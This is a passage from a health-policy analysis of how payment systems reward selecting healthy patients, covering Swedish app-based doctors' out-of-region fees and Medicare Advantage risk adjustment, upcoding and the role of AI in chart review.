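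The premium would also matter more for an AI service. A practice whose list doubles every year earns the premium on at least half of its patients, which adds about 23% to its payment for as long as the doubling lasts. Babylon had to recruit GPs to grow that fast, and an AI service would need far fewer. It would still need some as long as the NHS requires practices to offer the full range of care. According to Babylon's own figures, nearly a fifth of consultations had to be in person, and those patients would still need a doctor, a room and a way to get there.

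## Swedish app doctors paid by the visit

Swedish app companies earn a fee for each consultation while the patient stays registered with a local health centre, whereas the NHS paid Babylon for a patient only after that person had left their old practice. The Swedish companies can profit by attracting simple visits, even if they don't attract healthy people. The health centre is left with the harder visits and also bears much of the cost of the app.

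Sweden's 21 regions run its health care and fund most of it from their own income taxes. They pay health centres mainly by capitation, weighted for expected need. App companies usually work under different rules, which the regions wrote for people who fall ill away from home.

### One contract for the whole country

A patient law that took effect in January 2015 let Swedes seek outpatient care in any region at their home region's expense. It was meant for people such as commuters, students and those living near a regional border. According to Utredningen Behovsstyrd vård (2026), a government inquiry into needs-based care, neither the report behind the law nor the bill mentioned digital care or predicted that many more patients would travel.

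In 2015 Region Jönköping decided to pay for digital visits at the same rate as physical ones. The following year two companies, Min Doktor and then Kry, became subcontractors to private health centres there. Patients in other regions could consult the companies' doctors by app without travelling to Jönköping. When someone in Stockholm did so, Region Jönköping paid for the visit and billed Region Stockholm. One local contract thus gave a company access to patients and public money in all 21 regions.

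Region Sörmland, south-west of Stockholm, abolished patient charges for primary care in 2017. Several companies took subcontracts there, which let them offer free consultations to the whole country. By spring 2026, 12 companies were operating through six Sörmland health centres. The region has 300,000 residents but more than three million patients in its database.

The companies provided about 20,000 out-of-region consultations in 2016, just over 600,000 in 2018 and 2.7 million in 2025. The 2025 figure includes only consultations billed through Sörmland. The regions' bill rose from SEK 37 million in 2016 to SEK 1.07 billion in 2025 (a krona is worth roughly ten euro cents). The Swedish Competition Authority, whose findings appear in the OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Healthcare Sector* (2026), put the 2021 bill at just over SEK 800 million, or 1–2% of the regions' primary care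 budgets. Although this share was small, the regions had not planned for the spending and could not easily control it.

### An average price for simple visits

At first Jönköping charged other regions about 2,000 kronor per consultation. *An App Call a Day Keeps the Patient Away?* (Ellegård, Kjellsson and Mattisson, 2021) notes that this was roughly the average cost of a primary care visit. According to the inquiry, the price was also high because the regions expected patients from elsewhere to cause extra expense.

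An average visit is a poor guide to what an app doctor does, because the average includes long appointments with old people who have several diseases. A large share of app patients had rashes or respiratory infections, and few had high blood pressure. In 2017 the regions' association, then called SKL, estimated that an online consultation with a doctor cost SEK 650 to provide. At that price the 2016 consultations would have cost about SEK 13 million, so the regions paid about SEK 24 million more than the estimate.

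Only part of the SEK 24 million was a selection transfer, because a video call can also be cheaper than an in-person appointment for the same sore throat. The companies were also new and spending money on building their services.

The kind of risk adjustment used for capitation would not remove this transfer. A person with diabetes who uses an app for a sore throat is as profitable as a healthy person with the same complaint, because the health centre still treats the diabetes. The fee would have to reflect the difficulty of the visit, but the national fee varies only with the clinician's profession.

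The companies nevertheless attracted mostly healthy people. In a 2022 analysis cited by the inquiry, the Swedish agency for health and care analysis found that digital visits were most common among children, younger adults, city dwellers, people without chronic illness and the fairly well off. The opposite groups used physical visits more.

The range of complaints has since widened. Mental and behavioural disorders accounted for 21% of the consultations billed through Sörmland in 2025, and respiratory diseases for only 8%. Obesity was the most common single diagnosis, and several newer companies specialise in weight loss. Mental disorders and obesity are often long-term conditions, so the apps are no longer just a service for coughs and colds. But a company can still choose one profitable part of primary care and leave the rest to the health centre.

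### Five fees in ten years

SKL's board soon intervened because it considered the original payment unreasonably high, as SKL's *Patientavgifter vid digitala vårdmöten* (2018) records. SKL's recommendations cover what one region charges another, and each amount includes any patient fee.

| Date of decision | Doctor | Psychologist or counsellor | Other licensed staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (Jönköping's rate) | about 2,000 kronor | – | – |
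| January 2017 | 1,200 kronor | – | – |
| May 2017 | 650 kronor | 600 kronor | 300 kronor |
| June 2019 | 500 kronor | 425 kronor | 275 kronor |
| Early 2026 | 435 kronor | 405 kronor | 235 kronor |

The 2019 fee was a compromise. A review the year before had suggested 450 kronor for a doctor's visit, which it considered reasonable for an established business with many visits but not for one still being built up. SKL's *Utvecklingen av digitala vårdtjänster* (2019) reports that the companies thought the review allowed too little for development costs and work outside office hours. The regions' senior officials supported the 450-kronor fee, but some politicians feared that a steep cut would hold back services that patients clearly valued.

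The association asked the regions to apply the new rates by October 2019. By then renamed SKR, it restated them in *Rekommendation om ersättning för digitala vårdtjänster* (2020), and they remained in place until June 2026. The latest fee for a doctor is slightly below what the 2018 review proposed, before adjusting for inflation.

Between 2016 and 2025 the fee for a doctor's visit fell by three-quarters, while the number of consultations rose more than 130-fold. The cuts made each visit less profitable, but companies could still bill for any number of visits. At the 2025 volume, the latest cut would save the regions at most about SEK 175 million a year.

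### The health centre's share of the bill

The patient's home region pays for app visits out of its primary care funding. According to the OECD note, some regions deduct the cost from their payments to health centres, while others cover it from the central primary care budget, which leaves less for every centre. If a region pays centrally, a centre with mostly old patients helps to fund app visits by young people registered elsewhere in the region.

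A health centre could also offer video calls, but it would receive little or no extra money for them because capitation is supposed to cover them. Until June 2026, an app company could receive 500 kronor for a ten-minute call about a rash, while the patient's own health centre could receive nothing for the same call. The Competition Authority concluded that the two payment systems distorted competition.

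Some primary care managers told the authority that the companies could "cherry-pick" the best cases, leaving health centres with old and chronically ill patients and no less work. Whether the apps reduce the centres' work depends on how many consultations replace ordinary visits.

### The price change at age 20

Ellegård and colleagues, in a study published in *The Economic Journal* in January 2026, examined whether app consultations replaced ordinary doctor's visits or added to them. During the years they studied, the two largest app companies were free for patients until their 20th birthday and charged about €25 a consultation afterwards. The researchers followed 19- and 20-year-olds in Stockholm and Västra Götaland, Sweden's two largest regions, to see whether they responded to the charge by going to a health centre or stopped seeing a doctor.

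Other things also change at 20. Västra Götaland, for example, starts charging for visits to health centres. The researchers therefore measured how visits to health centres changed at 20 among people who reached that age before the apps became popular in mid-2016, and subtracted this from the change in 2018.

App consultations fell by half, or about 0.15 per person a year. Visits to doctors at health centres were 0.067 per person a year higher than expected from the older group's pattern. An estimated 45% of app consultations (0.067 divided by 0.15) had therefore replaced a visit in person, and the other 55% were extra. The true share that replaced a visit could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

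The share of app consultations that replaced ordinary visits also varied by complaint. Consultations for respiratory infections seemed to replace ordinary visits completely, while those for skin problems and reproductive health replaced few. Without the app, a nurse at a health centre might have told someone with a mild rash to treat it at home, and midwives normally handle contraception in Sweden. Few of the extra consultations just added a step before an in-person visit that the patient needed anyway.

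Earlier studies found less replacement. One estimated 12% for respiratory infections among public employees in California, and another found none in the Swedish region of Skåne. Ellegård and colleagues argue that such comparisons can miss sudden illnesses, which make a person more likely to use an app and to visit a clinic at the same time. Their method avoids this problem but provides little evidence about people of 70.

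These results suggest that the apps give health centres some relief, at least for young adults, contrary to the managers' claim that they give none. But the centres are spared fewer than one visit for every two app consultations, and mainly the easier visits.

### Who keeps the saving

If 100 app consultations replace 45 in-person visits, the total cost of care stays the same when an app consultation costs 45% as much to produce as a visit. Ellegård and colleagues estimated that it costs 36% as much, or between 42% and 52% if wages, consultation times or both are assumed to be equal. The extra care therefore cost society little or nothing to produce, and even less after counting the time patients saved. The researchers left out most fixed costs, including app development, on the grounds that health centres now run similar systems.

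The regions, however, paid a fee about twice the cost of the doctor's time. Gustav Kjellsson, one of the researchers, says in the University of Gothenburg's *Online Doctors* that the regions' costs come primarily from the payment model, not from producing the care. The study found no measurable harm to patients.

The 45% figure implies that 100 app consultations replace 45 ordinary visits. At a fee of 500 kronor, those consultations cost a region 50,000 kronor, or about 1,100 kronor per visit avoided. The amount was about 4,400 kronor at the original fee and is about 970 at the current one. The health centre doesn't recover this money when a visit is avoided, because its doctors and nurses are on salaries, but it gains some of their time, which it can give to patients who need it more.

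The extra consultations may still be worth having. Kjellsson points out that patients can't easily judge what care they need without medical help, and that easing worry has value. But the same budget has to pay for people who are seriously ill, and nobody decided that minor complaints, such as a 19-year-old's rash, should take priority over their care.

### When an online visit is cheaper

Dahlstrand, Le Nestour and Michaels (2025), in *Online versus In-Person Services*, studied people who had already asked for care, so their results do not depend on whether apps create demand. They used 2019 and 2020 data on patients registered at four clinics of a large Swedish company that offered both online and in-person consultations. At busy times, patients first met whichever online nurse was free. The nurse decided whether they needed a doctor and, if so, whether to book an online or in-person appointment.

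Some nurses chose online appointments for patients more often than other nurses did. Since chance largely determined which nurse a patient met, the researchers could compare similar patients who received different kinds of appointment. They had 4,664 cases that led to an appointment with a doctor.

The online consultations were three to four times cheaper and produced similar rates of diagnosis, prescription, referral and patient satisfaction. But they led to more emergency department visits and in-person follow-up appointments in the following 30 days, which cancelled most or all of the average saving. The researchers found no significant harm to health over the next three years.

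The average combines two very different groups of patients. For the 58% who had not been in hospital or an emergency department in the previous three years, online care was still about half as expensive after counting follow-ups. Sending the other patients online probably did not save money.

The two studies can be combined only roughly, because they covered different patients and the clinics' nurses had already screened out people who did not need a doctor. If an online consultation for a healthy patient costs half as much as a physical one, 100 of them cost about as much as the 45 physical visits they replace. If it costs the same as a physical one once follow-ups are included, as it did for the average patient, the 100 consultations cost more than twice as much as those 45 visits.

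A company with mostly simple cases may therefore be doing what a well-run health service would want. Sorting simple cases into online care makes that care cheap and, under a flat fee, profitable. A ban on selecting easy cases would lose much of the saving, while a lower fee would pass more of it to the public.

### What the companies offer patients

The companies' best argument is that they made primary care much easier to reach. In 2019 about 80% of patients at Kry, the largest company, had an appointment within half an hour. The Competition Authority found that the companies had improved access, encouraged ordinary health centres to go digital and often used staff without taking them away from other care. Doctors could treat patients anywhere in the country, which is useful in places that are short of staff.

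Access may matter most for psychological treatment, because its supply varies widely between regions. Utredningen Behovsstyrd vård accepts that the apps may have helped some people whose needs the ordinary system had neglected. But it sees little medical reason to publicly fund round-the-clock primary care, since most complaints can wait until the next day and a free telephone advice line is always open.

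At a meeting with the inquiry, most of the companies said that the payment system had been important for the growth of digital care but no longer worked well. They wanted clearer definitions and more predictable rules. One company had chosen not to use the out-of-region payment because it gave people with minor needs more resources than many chronically ill patients received.

### Fees, patient charges and contracts

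A lower national fee reduces the transfer on every visit, but a lower fee in just one region can increase transfers, because companies can move to other regions. When Region Stockholm reduced its own rates for digital care, a provider of online psychological treatment ended its contract with the region. Stockholm residents could still use the provider, but the region then had to pay more for their care through the out-of-region system.

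Other companies responded to prices in a similar way. In 2020 Stockholm introduced an extra payment for visits by people registered at other health centres, and several app companies opened clinics there. In 2023 Stockholm withdrew the payment and lowered its digital rates, and several companies then sold clinics there and sought contracts through Sörmland. As long as the national fee is available, a region cannot easily negotiate a lower one.

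Charging patients would reduce demand, as the 20th-birthday study shows. In 2018 SKL recommended a charge of at least 100 kronor for digital visits, after Sörmland had made them free. The Competition Authority also wanted regions to set charges so that patients would try their own health centre first. But a charge discourages useful visits as well as trivial ones, and it doesn't change the gap between the provider's fee and the cost of the remaining visits.

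The authority preferred that regions contract with the companies directly, which it expected to remove most of the competition problems. A region could then set its own conditions, check the companies' work and connect them to its medical records. It could also have companies compete for a contract, so that the public would share the savings when costs fell. But Stockholm's experience suggests that direct contracts will not last if a company can earn more by leaving and billing the same region through Sörmland.

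### Deciding what counts as care

Since 2017 the association, SKL, has said that companies should receive the fee only for "qualified" care. Simple advice does not count, and companies must first screen out people who don't need a doctor or who need a physical examination. In 2019 it reported that the companies sent 20–25% of people to self-care or a physical visit without charging for the contact.

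Later audits were much less favourable. In 2025 Region Sörmland examined records of 2024 consultations with Kry and Doktor.se and found that both had regularly billed for contacts that consisted only of a referral to in-person care, basic advice or a routine prescription renewal. According to *Nätläkare och utomlänsersättning*, a paper from the Swedish trade union confederation LO, Sörmland judged that about 60% of the visits the two companies billed for Stockholm residents did not qualify.

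In January 2026 Kry agreed to pay Region Stockholm SEK 18 million and to reduce its billing through Sörmland for Stockholm residents. The sum equals the fee for 36,000 doctor consultations. The regions that receive the bills have no contract with the companies and cannot inspect their records, so recovering the money took an audit by one region and an agreement with another.

In April 2026 the association issued a more detailed description of qualified care. This should help, but the boundary will remain difficult to draw. Much of the dispute concerns the first contact, in which someone decides whether the patient needs a medical assessment. Health centres' capitation covers this work. An app company that earns nothing for telling a patient to go to a clinic has a financial reason to find something to treat. Paying it the full fee for that advice would give it a reason to take on people it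 cannot help.

### The inquiry's plan to close the route

Successive inquiries have proposed changes to the system. In 2019 one proposed that people should choose a primary care provider only by registering with it. The government adopted a registration rule in 2022, but patients kept the right to make single visits elsewhere. A 2023 report proposed that home regions should pay only after an assessment of need. In 2025 a commission on productivity recommended abolishing the duty to pay for digital out-of-region visits.

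The inquiry Behovsstyrd vård, which reported in June 2026, proposes to change the law. Patients would lose the right to publicly funded care from a provider in another region if that care was entirely remote. A company in Sörmland could still treat Sörmland's residents by video, but it would need a contract in Skåne to treat people there. Regions would also have to offer their own residents remote care where it is medically suitable. Lann and Nergårdh (2026) presented the proposals in *En ny och stärkt vårdgaranti* and said that no publicly funded digital care should be entirely outside the ordinary chain of care.

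The inquiry also recommends that the regions abolish the separate digital fee. A home region would pay for remote care elsewhere only after the patient had an in-person appointment for the same problem, and it would pay the amount set in the other region's own contract. If someone from the far north registered with a health centre in Stockholm, a video call might cost the home region nothing, because Stockholm might pay its health centres nothing extra for such calls.

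This would stop companies from escaping a region's terms by moving their contracts, which was the main weakness of the earlier remedies. But the inquiry expects access at night to shrink and in some cases disappear, and patients' choice of services would depend on what each region decided to buy.

Most digital visits would probably come under the health centres' capitation, which removes the reward for extra visits but brings back the incentive to register healthy people. The inquiry foresees clinics trying to register patients who live too far away to use them, much as GP at Hand did in London. It also warns that a company might add a token amount of in-person care to get round the ban. It leaves the regions to prevent both through their contracts.

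### Billing for automated care

Sweden's national fee has no category for care by software alone. The association's rates cover contact with a doctor, a psychologist or counsellor, or another licensed professional. Companies can use AI to record symptoms and sort patients, but they receive the fee only if a licensed person provides qualified care.

Blodtrycksdoktorn, a company that treated high blood pressure online, relied heavily on automated questions and standard messages. An external review in February 2026 found that only 1–2% of its notes met the requirements for recording a patient's history, condition, assessment and treatment plan. The reviewers did not accept the automated questions as a substitute for a medical history, and Region Sörmland withdrew the company's approval in March.

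The inquiry's proposals leave direct treatment by AI unresolved. They define remote care as communication between a patient and health care staff, and the inquiry explicitly excludes direct contact between a patient and an AI because clear rules do not yet exist. Read literally, the proposed ban on remote-only care from other regions would not cover a service with no staff. This matters little while no fee exists for such a service, but it could reopen the route through Sörmland if the regions introduced one.

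AI could increase the companies' profits long before then. In April 2026 Swedish Radio reported that a doctor at Kry could see 100 patients in a day, and that the company ranked its doctors by speed and paid bonuses for seeing more patients per hour. Kry said it did not reward speed at the expense of quality. At the fee in force at the time, 100 patients would have brought in 50,000 kronor. If software takes patients' histories and drafts the notes, a doctor might see many more patients, and the regions would still pay the full fee for each.

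A fee based on cost would have to fall as the software improved, but the 2019 rates stayed in place for more than six years. Requiring a professional to take part limits how fast the bill can grow, but it also discourages cheaper care. Under the present rules, a company earns several hundred kronor if a doctor deals with a rash in a few minutes and nothing if its software helps the patient manage without a doctor. At least one company told the Competition Authority that it could do more to help patients treat themselves, but that this would need a different payment model.

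## Medicare Advantage: selection that survives risk adjustment

The proposal to weight English GP payments by each patient's own illnesses has a precedent in the United States. Since 2004 the federal government has paid private Medicare plans according to their members' diagnoses. The plans still attract people who cost less than the government pays for them. The plans also record more diagnoses than other providers, which raises the payments further.

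Medicare is public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Beneficiaries can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the plans had 34.9 million members in 2025, or 55% of those eligible, and will receive about $615 billion in 2026. Under open enrolment, a plan must accept everyone in its area who wants to join, at the same price.

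### From age and sex to diagnoses

In 1985 the government began paying private plans 95% of what it spent on similar people in traditional Medicare, expecting the plans to be more efficient. It judged similarity mainly by age, sex, disability and poverty. *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) reports that these characteristics explained only 1% of the variation in people's spending. Earlier researchers had found that people who moved to private plans had cost 20–37% less than comparable people who stayed in traditional Medicare.

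In 2004 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, introduced a formula with 70 groups of diseases. It determined 30% of the payment that year and all of it by 2007. To build the formula, CMS uses the records of people in traditional Medicare to estimate how much each disease group adds to the following year's spending. A person's risk score is the sum of the values that apply to them, scaled so that the national average is 1.0. If a person's records show several stages of one disease, only the most serious counts.

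In MedPAC's example of an 80-year-old man in 2022, Medicare paid his plan $6,726 for his age and sex and $1,284 for diabetes without complications, a total of $8,010. A diagnosis of vascular disease would have raised the payment to $11,630.

The payment also depends on the plan's bid, the price at which it offers to provide standard Medicare benefits. Nearly all plans bid below the maximum for their county, and they usually receive 65% or 70% of the difference as a rebate. They must spend the rebate on extra benefits or lower charges for members, although part of it covers administration and profit.

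### How much the score leaves out

The disease groups raised the share of variation explained to 11%. Much of the rest is chance, since nobody can tell in December who will break a hip in March. Selection depends on how much more an insurer can predict than the formula does. Brown and colleagues cite reviews which concluded that insurers could predict at least 20–25% of the variation.

Suppose an insurer can predict 25% of the variation in individual costs, including all the variation the formula explains. The old formula left 24 percentage points for the insurer to exploit, and the new one left 14. Because variance is measured in squared dollars, the typical gap between the insurer's forcast and the payment depends on the square roots of these shares. The gap was 0.49 standard deviations of individual costs under the old formula and 0.37 under the new one. A formula that explained eleven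 times as much variation narrowed the gap by only about a quarter.

### Two people with the same score

Medicare might pay a plan $10,000 for each of two people of the same age with the same recorded diagnoses, even though one is expected to cost $6,000 and the other $14,000. A plan that enrolled both would break even. If it attracted only the cheaper person, it would gain $4,000 without being any more efficient. The other person would stay in traditional Medicare, so the government would spend $24,000 on the two instead of $20,000. The plan's gain would therefore come from the public budget, whereas in systems where insurers compensate one another for differences in risk, it might come from a competing insurer.

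With better prediction, the plan could tell the two people apart, but it still couldn't refuse the more expensive one. It can only try to influence who applies.

| Share of members who are the cheaper type | Average cost | Plan's gain per member |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $9,200 | $800 |
| 80% | $7,600 | $2,400 |
| 100% | $6,000 | $4,000 |

The value of a good forecast depends on how precisely a plan can act on it. A plan might know exactly who will be cheap to cover and still have to advertise to everyone. If its campaign brings in 60 low-cost people for every 40 high-cost ones, the plan gains $800 per member, or $300 after campaign costs of $500 per member.

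Selection can also raise later payments, because CMS bases them on spending in traditional Medicare. If everyone with this risk score who costs $6,000 joined a plan, only those who cost $14,000 would remain in traditional Medicare. The payment for this score would eventually rise to $14,000, and plans would gain $8,000 per member. MedPAC thinks a milder version of this could happen as traditional Medicare shrinks, but it has so far found that selection changes little as the plans' share of a local market grows.

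### How plans can influence who joins

Plans can change their mix of enrollees by offering extra benefits such as gym memberships, which are worth more to an active person than to someone who is housebound. They can also choose where and to whom they advertise, and earlier studies cited by Brown and colleagues found that plans' advertisements targeted healthy people.

A plan can also deter people who are already ill by leaving respected specialists out of its network, as van de Ven and colleagues point out. Prior authorisation, the requirement that a plan approve a treatment before paying for it, mainly affects people who need a lot of care. But it can also prevent useless treatment, so its use doesn't show that a plan is trying to deter them.

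Brown and colleagues found that good health was more closely associated with satisfaction in private plans than in traditional Medicare. The sickest members were also the most likely to leave the plans. These patterns could arise because plans treated ill members worse or because ill people dislike restrictions on their choice of doctor.

Some selection happens without any effort by the plan. A person who avoids doctors will cost less than their diagnoses suggest and may not mind a small network. MedPAC says the available data often make it impossible to separate the causes of selection.

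Very ill people are not always unprofitable for plans. MedPAC found no meaningful selection in either direction among people with kidney failure, who have their own payment formula. In 2023, payments to plans for this group exceeded the plans' medical costs by 12%.

### What happened after 2004

Park, Basu and colleagues found in *Service-Level Selection* that the diagnosis-based formula made plans less likely to avoid high-cost people, which was one of its aims. But a plan that stops avoiding people with heart disease can still attract the ones who cost least to treat. Brown and colleagues tested whether plans did this.

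The researchers used a national survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year, linked to payment records, from 1994 to 2006. Private plans did not report what their members cost, so they studied people who had spent a full year in traditional Medicare. They calculated each person's score under the new formula, even for years before it existed, and compared those who then joined a private plan with those who stayed. The data included more than 1,500 moves to private plans.

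Before 2004, people who joined Medicare Advantage plans had cost $2,847 a year less than those who stayed in traditional Medicare, and their average risk score was 0.305 lower. After 2004, the gap in scores shrank by about a third, but the gap in actual costs did not shrink. Relative to those who stayed, the new members had cost over $1,200 less than their scores predicted.

The formula predicted costs well for people who joined before plans had any reason to respond to it, but it became less accurate once plans' payments depended on it.

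Brown and colleagues explain this by the wide differences in cost among ill people. A plan receives about $3,500 for someone with a risk score of 0.5, so it can't gain more than that. Among people with a score of 5, a plan that avoided the costliest tenth would gain over $9,000 on each of the others. Diagnosis-based payment made it worthwhile for plans to look for relatively low-cost people among those with high scores.

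For example, the risk-adjustment formula put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in one group, although treating breast cancer cost about $1,900 less per year than treating prostate cancer. After 2004, women in the group became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. The researchers could see who joined but not how the plans had attracted them.

They also used death rates as a proxy for cost so that they could include all members, not just those who moved. The difference in death rates that remained after adjusting for the risk score implied that selection had raised overpayments by $317 per member. General increases in the plans' rates brought the total rise to between $736 and $988.

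These estimates are imprecise, and they come from the first three years of a formula that CMS has since revised. Studies of 2007 and 2008 disagreed about whether selection had fallen. But MedPAC now estimates that selection raised payments by 9–11% in every year from 2015 to 2023, so the problem was not confined to the transition.

### Finding more diagnoses

A plan can also raise the payment for its existing members by recording more of their illnesses. This form of upcoding need not involve a false diagnosis. Traditional Medicare pays mostly for procedures, so its doctors have little reason to record every condition. CMS uses those incomplete records to set how much each disease group adds to a plan's payment. A plan that records every condition a member has therefore receives more than that person would have cost in traditional Medicare.

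Geruso and Layton studied the effect in 2020 using county data. According to MedPAC's summary, people's risk scores rose about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after they joined a plan, and about 2% faster in the second. That would add about $600 to a $10,000 payment after one year and $800 after two. Later estimates for all members are higher, with MedPAC calculating that plans' scores in 2023 were 17% above those of comparable people in traditional Medicare.

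Real differences in health are unlikely to explain most of this. MedPAC cites Kronick and colleagues, who found that plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate chronic kidney disease 56% more often. Oseran and colleagues checked laboratory data and medical records and found that neither condition was more common among plan members. They did find more diabetes, so some of the extra diagnoses reflect illness.

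About half of the 2023 difference came from health risk assessments and chart reviews. The assessments are often done at an annual check-up or a home visit. In chart reviews, plans search medical records for diagnoses that doctors did not report, and these reviews alone brought in about $24 billion. Doctors' employers can also raise patients' risk scores. In a 2025 study by Meyers and colleagues, also cited by MedPAC, patients' scores rose by 25% within two years of their doctor joining a corporate primary care practice. The patients did not use correspondingly more care, and scores based on their prescriptions did not rise.

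Upcoding also helps a plan compete. MedPAC gives a hypothetical example of two plans with identical members, each costing $900 a month. One plan records enough diagnoses for a risk score of 0.97 and receives a rebate of $15 per member. The other reaches 1.03 and receives $52, which lets it offer better dental care or lower charges. Members therefore have a reason to choose the plan that records more diagnoses, even if it is no better at treating them.

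### The $76 billion estimate

MedPAC projects that the government will spend 14% more on plan members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare.

| Source of the difference | Share of what traditional Medicare would spend | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rates, before selection and coding | −1% | −$3 billion |
| Favourable selection | +11% | +$57 billion |
| Coding, after CMS's standard reduction | +4% | +$22 billion |
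| Total | +14% | +$76 billion |

"Favourable selection" means selection that remains after risk adjustment and benefits the plans. To estimate it, MedPAC compares what people cost in the year before they joined a plan with what their risk scores predicted, then adjusts for later changes in their costs and for people leaving. It estimates that in 2023 the plans' members would have cost traditional Medicare 9% less than their risk scores predicted.

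The plans also appear to save money. For every $100 that traditional Medicare would have spent, they expected to spend $82 on medical care and $13 on administration and profit. They received another $19 in rebates, which pay for most of their extra benefits. Members therefore receive part of the selection transfer, unlike the patients of the imaginary practice's digital competitor.

People who stay in traditional Medicare help fund the higher payments to Medicare Advantage plans. MedPAC estimates that these payments add about $175 a year to each person's premium, whichever option they choose. But traditional Medicare still pays for each service, so the departure of healthy people does not leave its doctors with the kind of deficit the imaginary practice had.

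The industry disputes the estimate. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the Better Medicare Alliance, which promotes private plans, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that put the coding difference at only 1.5–2%. At 2%, MedPAC's total would fall to about $65 billion if the difference is measured after CMS's standard reduction, or about $32 billion if it is measured before. Neither correction would change the estimate for selection.

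That estimate relies on people who moved from traditional Medicare, but many members join a plan as soon as they become eligible. MedPAC adjusts for some differences between the groups and cites two recent studies that found even stronger selection among new enrollees. Critics also object that CMS's spending figures include people who have only hospital cover and cannot join a plan. MedPAC repeated its comparison without them, and the result changed by no more than one percentage point except in the pandemic years 2020 and 2021.

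Other objections concern how to interpret the total. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy centre in California, notes that it also reflects rules that Congress wrote, including bonuses for highly rated plans. An industry statement in Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* says that MedPAC ignores the plans' value to members and taxpayers. Extra benefits have value, but that does not make the payments equal to what traditional Medicare would have spent.

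The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects a smaller difference of 5–10%, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended its overpayment analysis at an insurance lobby's event in September, according to Pifer Parduhn's *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event* (2026). The size of the overpayment is uncertain, but even the CBO's lower projection amounts to tens of billions of dollars a year.

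### New limits on coding

By law, CMS must reduce all plans' risk scores by at least 5.9% to offset extra coding of diagnoses. It may reduce them further but never has. A uniform reduction penalises plans that record few diagnoses and still leaves plans that record many with a profit. In 2024, coding by the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare's level to about 20% above it.

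Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a revised formula that is better targeted. It drops some diagnoses that plans recorded unusually often and gives others the same value at every level of severity. Diabetes with complications, for example, now raises payments no more than diabetes without them. MedPAC estimates that in 2024 the coding difference would have been about 9% under the new formula alone, compared with 18% under the old one. The heaviest coders generally had the largest reductions. Plans responded by lowering their bids, and their rebates still reached a record in 2026.

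But if a plan receives the same payment for everyone with diabetes, it gains by attracting those without complications. The revision may therefore have reduced some upcoding while increasing the selection that remains after risk adjustment. MedPAC's estimate cannot yet show whether this happened, because the selection data end in 2023, the year before the phase-in began.

In January 2026 CMS proposed to update the formula for 2027. The current version uses diagnoses from 2018 to predict spending in 2019, while the new one would have used diagnoses from 2023 and spending in 2024, according to the consultancy Forvis Mazars (2026). Together, the January proposals would have raised payments by only 0.09%. The insurers' association, AHIP (2026), supported using newer data but argued that the combined changes would leave funding well below the cost of care.

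CMS received nearly 47,000 comments and dropped the new formula in April. It also kept the coding reduction at 5.9%, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. The American Hospital Association (2026) reports that payments will now rise by 2.48%, or more than $13 billion.

CMS kept one limit on chart reviews. From 2027 it will count a diagnosis from a chart review only if the plan has linked the review to a record of care or the person has changed insurers. It will also exclude diagnoses from telephone calls without video.

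Audits are meant to catch diagnoses that the medical record does not support. In 2023 CMS adopted a rule that let it apply the error rate from a sample of a plan's members to many more of them, but a federal court struck the rule down in September 2025. On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed audit changes that it expects would recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). Even a perfect audit would leave in place accurate diagnoses that traditional Medicare would not have recorded.

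### Prediction by AI on both sides

Insurers already use AI to find diagnoses. MedPAC cites 2020 documents from two data companies, Optum and Blue Health Intelligence, as evidence that some plans and their contractors use AI to choose the charts most likely to raise revenue. For its audits of 2019 payments, CMS also used a predictive model, to select the 10 percent of each plan's members whose risk scores were likely to fall most.

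Cheaper software could let plans search many more records for diagnoses. Among the 20 most common disease groups, an extra diagnosis is worth about $3,400 a year to the plan on average. Assuming a nurse's review costs $50 per chart, it pays for itself if at least one chart in 68 contains a new diagnosis of that value. Assuming software can read a chart for $1, one in 3,400 is enough, and the plan can afford to search every member's records. The 2027 rule will reduce the payment for diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, but not for those that software suggests to a doctor during an ordinary visit.

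The evidence that plans exploit errors in the formula when attracting members is less direct. Brown and colleagues observed the resulting enrolment pattern, but their data end in 2006, long before current AI. Their figures can illustrate the effect of better forecasts. If insurers could predict 35% of the variation in costs while the formula still explained 11%, the typical gap between forecast and payment would be as wide as it was before 2004. If the formula also improved, explaining 25%, the gap would be about a third narrower.

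CMS could use machine learning to improve the risk-adjustment formula, but a more detailed formula could also offer more ways to profit from upcoding. Laboratory results and prescriptions could help check the diagnoses that plans supply. MedPAC instead recommends using two years of diagnoses, ignoring those found only in health risk assessments, and then removing any remaining coding difference.

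Sharing actual costs, as van de Ven and colleagues propose for the most expensive people, would reduce the profit from selection without requiring better prediction. If the government covered half of any loss and took back half of any gain, a plan would earn $2,000 instead of $4,000 by attracting the $6,000 person. However, the plan would also keep only half of what it saved by becoming more efficient.

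A payment formula based on diagnosis might not prevent selection by capability either. Among people with diabetes, an AI service that offered only advice and repeat prescriptions would attract mainly those with a stable condition, but it would receive the average diabetes payment for each of them.

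## Insurers that must pay for having healthy members: the US marketplaces and the Netherlands

When a Medicare Advantage plan attracts people who cost less than their risk scores predict, the government bears the loss. In the American marketplaces for people who buy their own insurance, other insurers would bear it, so the law makes insurers with healthy members pay those with sick ones. The Netherlands does something similar through a national fund. The health plans that Harvard University offered its staff in the 1990s, a much smaller market, show what can happen without such payments.

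### How Harvard's most generous plan closed

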